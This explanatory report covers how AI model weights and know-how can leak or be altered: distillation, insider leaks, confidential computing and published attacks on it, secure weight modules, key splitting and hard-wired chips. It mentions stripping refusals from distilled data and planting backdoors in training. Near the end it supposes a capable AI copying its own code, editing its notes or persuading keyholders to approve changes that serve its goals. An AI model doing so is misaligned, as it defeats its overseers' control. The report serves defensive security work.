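In March 2023 a Stanford team used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 examples of instructions and responses for less than $500, then trained the smallest LLaMA model on them for less than $100. In the team's first tests, the new model, Alpaca, behaved much like OpenAI's. But later that year, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* reported that models trained this way mostly picked up the style of the proprietary models' answers. They remained far less able than those models on tasks that the examples didn't cover well.

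More ambitious projects collect far more answers and concentrate on the skills they want. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each answer averaged 1,000 tokens, that would be 16 billion tokens, or 0.05% of the text that DeepSeek used to train V4. But a model can learn much more from a good worked solution to a hard coding problem than from a random web page.

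A limit on outgoing data can't stop distillation, because the developer has to send answers to its paying customers. At four characters per token, those 16 billion tokens would be about 64 gigabytes, or less than 3 megabytes per account. The developer can look for groups of accounts that ask suspiciously systematic questions, and it can hide the model's intermediate reasoning, which is especially useful for training. Both measures make distillation harder, but a patient rival can spread its questions over more accounts and make them look more ordinary.

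The rival ends up with its own model, which it can edit freely, but not with the original. Brown and colleagues note that distilled models usually perform significantly worse than the originals. Attempts to recover exact weights by querying a model have worked only on very simple models or on a single layer of a larger one. The rival also needs a decent model to start from and enough computing power to train it.

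Distillation doesn't automatically copy the original's safeguards. The rival can delete every refusal from the collected answers before training. But the rival may also copy traits it didn't want. In Draganov and colleagues' experiment, models developed a bias in favor of Ronald Reagan after training on answers that never mentioned him.

### Know-how in people's heads

Someone who knows how a developer makes its models can build a similar one without taking the developer's files. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extend RAND's earlier work on weights to this kind of know-how, such as a more efficient design or a better way to select training data. They consulted 20 experts and identified 44 ways for an adversary to obtain this know-how.

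Many of these routes don't involve hacking. The experts thought that attackers of every level, from amateurs to the best-resourced states, could feasibly exploit human weaknesses. A major example in the report is employees who talk too freely at conferences or social events. Even if an access rule covers the repository that holds a training recipe, the recipe may also appear in design documents, chat messages and slides, and the people who wrote it remember it.

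Unlike weights, a valuable idea may be short enough to pass on in conversation. Participants in RAND's workshop said that insights as important as the attention mechanism, the central idea behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Engineers who move to a rival also take such ideas with them.

As the main defence, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing up the knowledge so that each employee learns only what the job requires and few know all of it. Against the most capable states, a developer might also need isolated buildings and restrictions on remote work and travel. Dividing up the knowledge, like shrinking the group with access, leaves fewer people able to notice sabotage.

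Stolen know-how is less useful than stolen weights at first but may be more useful later. A thief with the weights of a leading model can run it straight away. Using the know-how still requires chips, data and skilled staff, but it can help the thief build several generations of models. The weights also reveal some of the methods used to create them.

Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a nearly threefold reduction each year. A rival that obtained a full year of another company's unpublished improvements might therefore train an equivalent model with 10,000 chips instead of 30,000. A single technique would save much less, and some techniques lose their value within weeks because other researchers discover them independently.

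RAND doesn't assume that every such leak is harmful. Wider knowledge of a technique that improves medical reasoning could do a lot of good, and researchers disagree about whether general improvements should spread. Whether or not a leak is harmful, it lets people outside the company build a comparable system that the developer's access rules don't cover.

### Building a similar system independently

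Other developers can also reach the same abilities independently. The best open models have stayed close behind the best closed ones, and once someone publishes a model with those abilities, anyone with suitable hardware can modify it.

At first, the cost of training stops most organisations from building a similar model. If better methods cut that cost to a third each year and nothing else changed, a training run that costs $300 million today would cost $100 million next year and about $11 million in three years. Cheaper chips may reduce the cost further. Many others could therefore end up with a similar model even if the developer keeps its own secret.

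An independent model doesn't help an attacker who wants to corrupt a particular company's product. But it may be just as good as a stolen one for someone who wants a capable model without safeguards, and there is no theft to prosecute.

Access controls can at most delay that second kind of user. Even a few months could be valuable if a new model can find dangerous flaws in widely used software, because the software's makers could fix them before attackers got a similar model. The developer has to protect the know-how and watch for distillation as well as guard the weights, or the delay may be shorter than it expects.

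How much danger a leak adds depends partly on what people can already download. Bengio and colleagues call this added danger the marginal risk. They point out that when releases are judged this way, each new open model can look acceptable because it is only slightly more dangerous than the last, while the total risk keeps growing. A developer could make the same mistake with security by deciding each year that its model is no longer worth guarding because a rival has published one almost as capable.

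## Could hardware or cryptography make the restriction binding?

Most access controls are settings that a system's administrators can change. An administrator can add a name to the access list, grant an exception to code review or switch off a log. Some developers and researchers want to replace trust in administrators with a mechanism that administrators can't secretly override. An administrator could still unplug or destroy a machine, but somebody would notice, and doing so wouldn't produce a modified model.

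### Hiding a model from the computer's owner

A developer can encrypt its weights so that a thief who copies the file can't read them. But a server normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model. On an ordinary server, the weights then sit unencrypted in memory, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Anyone who controls the operating system or the hypervisor (the program that divides one physical server among several customers) can read them there.

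Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. Suppose a developer wants to run its model on rented servers without trusting the company that owns them:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and keeps the key on a separate key server. It doesn't matter who can copy the encrypted file.
2. The rented server starts a protected virtual machine, often called an enclave. The processor encrypts everything the enclave keeps in memory, using a key that the hypervisor never has.
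3. The processor calculates a hash of the software the enclave started with and signs a report containing that hash. This step is called attestation. The signing key is unique to the chip, and a chain of certificates links it to the chip's maker.
4. The key server checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved programs. It releases the key only if both are correct.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights and begins answering requests.

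*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes the enclave technology built into AMD's server processors, which treats the hypervisor as hostile and is designed to detect tampering with the enclave's memory.

Suppose an administrator at the cloud company adds a few lines to the program that runs the model, so that it copies the weights to a hidden folder. The altered program has a different hash, so the key server does not release the key, however senior the administrator is. The server would also withhold the key from a program altered to change the weights after loading them, so the check protects the weights against modification as well as copying.

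But the report describes only the software the enclave started with. If someone later exploits a flaw in the approved program, the report won't show it. Someone also has to maintain the list of approved programs, and an employee who can add to the list can approve their own program. Confidential computing therefore shifts power from hundreds of administrators to the few people who control that list.

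Large models run mainly on graphics processors, so the protection has to cover those too. Nvidia's recent chips have a confidential mode, and in the Blackwell tests a well-configured system could run almost as fast with it as without it. But according to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), the mode on Nvidia's H100 depends on a trusted Intel or AMD processor in the same server, so a flaw in that processor can also undermine the graphics chip's protection.

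Researchers disagree about whether the weights are encrypted in the graphics processor's memory. The Blackwell paper describes them as encrypted. According to *CloakLM* (2026), they are unencrypted on both Blackwell and the older Hopper chips, and only access rules protect them. *CloakLM* gives a plausible reason: the chip reads the weights constantly, and decrypting them each time would slow it down too much. If the weights are unencrypted, anyone who gets past the access rules can read them directly.

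Encryption also doesn't necessarily reveal tampering. *Tessera* (2026), a design for protecting weights on small devices, has this weakness. Someone who can write to the device's memory could flip a few bits of the encrypted weights, corrupting the decrypted ones undetected. The proposed remedy is a tree of hashes. The device hashes each block of weights, then hashes those hashes together, and so on until a single hash remains, which it stores in protected hardware. The device can then use the stored hash to check each block as it loads.

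Gekker and colleagues rank confidential computing as their fourth most important priority. Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring it to their live services. Most of this work covers running finished models. Training is less well protected, even though an insider could do more lasting damage there. A backdoor planted during training would enter the enclave as part of the approved weights.

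### What the signed report takes for granted

A key server accepts a report because a genuine chip signed it. This assumes that the chip has no serious design flaw, that its secrets are still secret, and that nobody has tampered with the server. In 2025 and 2026 researchers showed that each of these assumptions can fail.

Some of the attacks need physical access. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes one, disclosed in October 2025, that observes the traffic between a server's processor and its memory with a device built from second-hand parts. The paper puts the device's cost at under $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000. The team extracted signing keys from fully updated Intel machines, which let them produce valid reports for software running with no protection. They also passed Nvidia's check while running work outside any enclave.

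The chip makers didn't dispute the results. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no fix for the same reason. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it can't fix the memory encryption in its current processors with an update.

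The equipment soon became cheaper. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, used a device with $159 of parts that an attacker can install during one short visit. On Intel machines, the device let them give their own program the hash of a trusted one, so their program passed attestation. They suggest the attacker could be a dishonest technician, someone who handled the server during delivery, or someone acting on a government order.

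Other attacks need only software. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, attacked the first generation of AMD processors with this protection. These chips use a different signing key for each version of their internal software. The chip derives all the keys from one permanent secret with a one-way calculation, so someone who breaks an old version can't work out the key for a newer one. Shen and Qin extracted the permanent secret. With it, an attacker can sign reports for any version, including an update that AMD issues to fix the problem.

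In November 2026, researchers disclosed two more software attacks on AMD processors, Mior and Skyfall. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that Mior could read and change an enclave's memory in all 1,000 attempts, and could make a malicious enclave's report describe a harmless one. Skyfall recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine. AMD had fixes for its own components by August, but it planned to send server makers the broader updates in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior, so some servers are probably still exposed.

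A report can also be genuine but come from the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. A customer could check a legitimate server's report and then unknowingly send encrypted data to a malicious server. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. A developer could send the key to the weights to the wrong machine in the same way.

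The key server can't take back a key it has released. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) presents this as a general limitation of attestation. If a developer learns in November that its servers' processors have a flaw, it can stop releasing keys to those servers, but an attacker who obtained a key in August still has it.

These were laboratory demonstrations, and most require control of the server's hypervisor and startup software. An ordinary intruder would find that control hard to get, but the server's owner already has it, and confidential computing is supposed to keep the owner out. The demonstrations support the critic's 2025 argument that a cloud company's executives could have Anthropic's weights extracted, although none of the attacks targeted Amazon's Nitro system.

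Confidential computing is still worth using. If a developer uses it on its own guarded premises, a remote attacker has to find a flaw in the processor as well as a way into the server. A customer who rents servers has to trust whoever guards the building. According to Chuang and colleagues, some users of enclaves now accept reports only from processors they know to be in a secure location. This is sensible, but it makes the protection depend on people again.

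### A safe that can run the model

Gekker and colleagues also want a device stronger than an enclave, called the secure weight module. Even the best enclaves depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. Chip makers adapted enclaves from general-purpose processors and didn't design them to withstand a long campaign by a leading state's hackers.

The proposed module would hold the weights and do all the model's calculations inside one tamper-resistant box. It would have only fixed circuits for the operations the model needs, with no operating system, hypervisor or general-purpose instructions. The weights would be stored in write-once memory. Questions, intermediate results and answers would use separate memory, and the connections between the two areas would prevent the weights from leaving the box. A separate circuit would check for invalid operations.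 If the box detected someone trying to open it, it would erase its secrets.

Banks already use a simpler device of this kind, the hardware security module, which signs messages without revealing its key. A module for AI is much harder to build because it has to contain the equivalent of a full graphics processor. But its circuits would be simpler than an ordinary processor's, so engineers might be able to prove mathematically that it has certain security properties.

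The module still has to output answers, which reveal something about the weights. Gekker and colleagues suggest that it could withhold the model's reasoning, give only the most likely next words instead of a probability for every word, add a little random noise, and watch for suspicious patterns of questions. They acknowledge that a rival could still use the answers to train an imitation, and call this an open problem.

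Nobody can buy such a module yet. Gekker and colleagues think a complete one is probably several years from production. Specialist firms estimate that the tamper-resistant casing alone would take 18 months to four years to develop. The module is meant to be less than 10% slower than unprotected hardware.

If someone had tampered with the model during training, even a perfect module would protect the tampered version. The training cluster would also have its own copies of the weights, so the developer would have to secure or delete those.

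*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes an approach closer to current practice. The developer would keep its most sensitive models on isolated networks called weight enclaves, each housed in a single building and running only authorised software. Unlike the sealed box, these networks have to support training, fine-tuning and the installation of new code, so the people who authorise software could still change the model.

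### Splitting a key among several people

Each of these designs leaves someone with a powerful key, such as the one that decrypts the weights or the one that signs the list of approved programs. A developer can avoid trusting one person by splitting the key into shares. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. It works because determining a straight line takes two points.

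Suppose the secret is 11 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The arithmetic is modulo 17, which means dividing each result by 17 and keeping the remainder. The developer picks a random slope, here 4, and draws the line

*f*(*x*) = 11 + 4*x* (mod 17).

The secret is the line's value at *x* = 0. Each holder gets the value at another point:

- Alice gets *f*(1) = 15.
- Ben gets *f*(2) = 19, which leaves 2.
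- Chloe gets *f*(3) = 23, which leaves 6.

The developer then destroys its own record of the secret and the slope. If Alice and Ben meet, they can find the slope by subtracting her share from his, which gives 2 − 15 = −13, or 4 modulo 17. Going back one step from Alice's point gives the secret, 15 − 4 = 11. Ben and Chloe get the slope from 6 − 2 = 4, and going back two steps from Ben's point gives 2 − 8 = −6, which is also 11 modulo 17. Alice and Chloe's shares are two steps apart and differ by 6 − 15 = −9, or 8 modulo 17, so the slope is half of that, 4, and going back one step from Alice's point again gives 11.

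Alice learns nothing about the secret from her share alone. Her point fits a secret of 0 if the slope is 15, a secret of 1 if the slope is 14, and so on, with exactly one slope for each of the 17 possible secrets. Because the developer chose the slope at random, all 17 remain equally likely. More computing power wouldn't help her, because her share doesn't contain the missing information. Cutting a password in half would be much less secure, because each holder would already know half of it. To split a real key, developers use the same method but replace 17 with a prime about 77 digits long.

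Any two holders can also recover the secret without the third. If two holders lose their shares, the secret is lost, along with any weights that only this key could decrypt. Requiring more holders makes collusion harder but increases the risk that lost shares will make the secret unrecoverable. The table assumes that each holder has a 1% chance of turning dishonest and a 1% chance of losing their share each year, and that all these events are independent.

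| Holders needed | Enough turn dishonest to recover the key | Too few shares remain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0001% | 3% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 0.001% |

Splitting a key among five people so that any three can reconstruct it is safer than requiring two of three, because misuse takes three colluding holders instead of two and the key survives the loss of two shares instead of one. But a chief executive could order three employees to hand over their shares, so some holders should work for other organisations, preferably in other countries.

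The method is also vulnerable when Alice and Ben combine their shares on a laptop, because anyone who controls the laptop gets the whole key and no longer needs Alice or Ben. They could combine the shares inside protected hardware instead. With some signature schemes, each holder can produce part of a signature separately, so nobody ever has to assemble the key. Even then, the holders need to know what they are signing.

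### Weights that nobody can rewrite

A simpler idea is to put the model in hardware that can't be rewritten. Besides enclaves, *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes two ways to tie a model to hardware. One makes the weights work only on a chip with a particular physical fingerprint, and the other builds them permanently into a chip's transistors.

Taalas, a Toronto startup, already makes chips with built-in weights, though for speed and efficiency rather than security. AMD completed its purchase of the company on 17 November 2026 for about $2.9 billion, including up to $1.4 billion in conditional payments, according to the Korean news report *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026). The first Taalas chip, HC1, runs only Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and produces almost 17,000 tokens a second, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon*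 (2026). A second chip is meant for models with about 20 billion weights, so a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro would need about 140 of them.

An intruder can't rewrite transistors over the internet, so these chips protect the integrity of the weights very well, but the model's behaviour can still change. Taalas says customers can fine-tune the model with low-rank adapters, small sets of extra numbers that the chip combines with its fixed weights. In the simplest case, an adapter effectively changes *W* to *W* + *uv*ᵀ, the same form as the edit that Huynh and Hardouin used to plant a false fact about the moon landing. An attacker who could load an adapter might therefore make a similar edit without changing the built-in weights.

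A maker could leave out adapters, but the system prompt, tools and permissions would probably still be in ordinary files. An administrator could also send customers' requests to a different server, leaving the unaltered chip unused.

A more general objection to unchangeable code is that it protects only the stored copy. Someone can copy a program from read-only memory into ordinary memory, edit the copy and run it on another computer. A capable AI system might do this itself or, if it couldn't read its own code, write a new system with the same goals. A fixed program's behaviour can also change if the program follows instructions from a file that people can edit. For example, an AI agent that reads its own notes before each task can change its behaviour by changing the notes.

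This objection is mostly right, but copying the weights from the chip is harder than it sounds. The chip can be built without any way to read them out, and recovering them from the transistors would presumably take a well-equipped laboratory. A thief would do better to target the developer, which needs the weights to design the chip, or the factory, which needs the design to make it. Nobody needs to steal the weights in HC1, because anyone can download Llama 3.1. Building weights into a chip can therefore stop others from changing them in the developer's own system, but it does little to stop others from obtaining a version they can change.

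### Who is allowed to repair it?

If nobody can change a system, its developer can't repair it either. Suppose a developer finds that its model writes insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. The developer can return to an earlier checkpoint the same day if the weights are on a server, but has to replace the chips if the weights are built into the silicon. Taalas changes only two of the more than 100 layers in its chip for each new model, but the company still estimates that a new design takes about two months. Until the new chips arrive, the developer has to filter the model's answers, shut the service down or accept the flaw.

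Hard-wired models also become outdated. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* notes that Llama 3.1 dates from mid-2024 and calls that quite old for an AI model. A developer that wanted to stay competitive would soon replace its unchangeable system, and whoever chose the replacement would decide how the new model behaved.

An update mechanism avoids this delay, but an attacker can use it too. AMD can send signed updates to its confidential computing processors, which is how it is dealing with Skyfall. But according to Unmitigated Risk, a personal blog on security, Google found a flaw in February 2025 in how AMD's processors checked those signatures, which could have let an attacker install a malicious update. Intel has the opposite problem because no update can change the memory encryption in its current processors, even to fix it.

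Gekker and colleagues therefore require even the secure weight module to support patches and new keys. This is difficult because an update changes the hash that outsiders use to recognise a genuine module, so they need some way to tell the update from an attack. Gekker and colleagues also want developers to decide early who will create, hold and replace the keys. With enclaves, the chip maker does this by default.

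A developer can narrow the repair route by requiring more approvals for some interventions than for others. Stopping a model is usually less dangerous than changing it, so the developer might let any one of five keyholders pause the service but require three to approve an update. The developer could also publish the hash of each update a week before it takes effect, to give reviewers time to object.

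Urgent repairs can't wait a week, so the developer might let a smaller group of keyholders restore an earlier approved version, but not install a new one. An attacker might use this to restore a version with a known flaw. AMD tried to prevent a similar problem by stopping old software on its processors from being passed off as new. The developer would have to keep a list of versions that nobody may restore, and decide who can edit it.

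The keyholders may also misjudge an update, and a capable AI system might persuade them to approve a change that serves its goals. Some keyholders will eventually resign or die, and whoever appoints their successors can control the system after filling only three of the five places.
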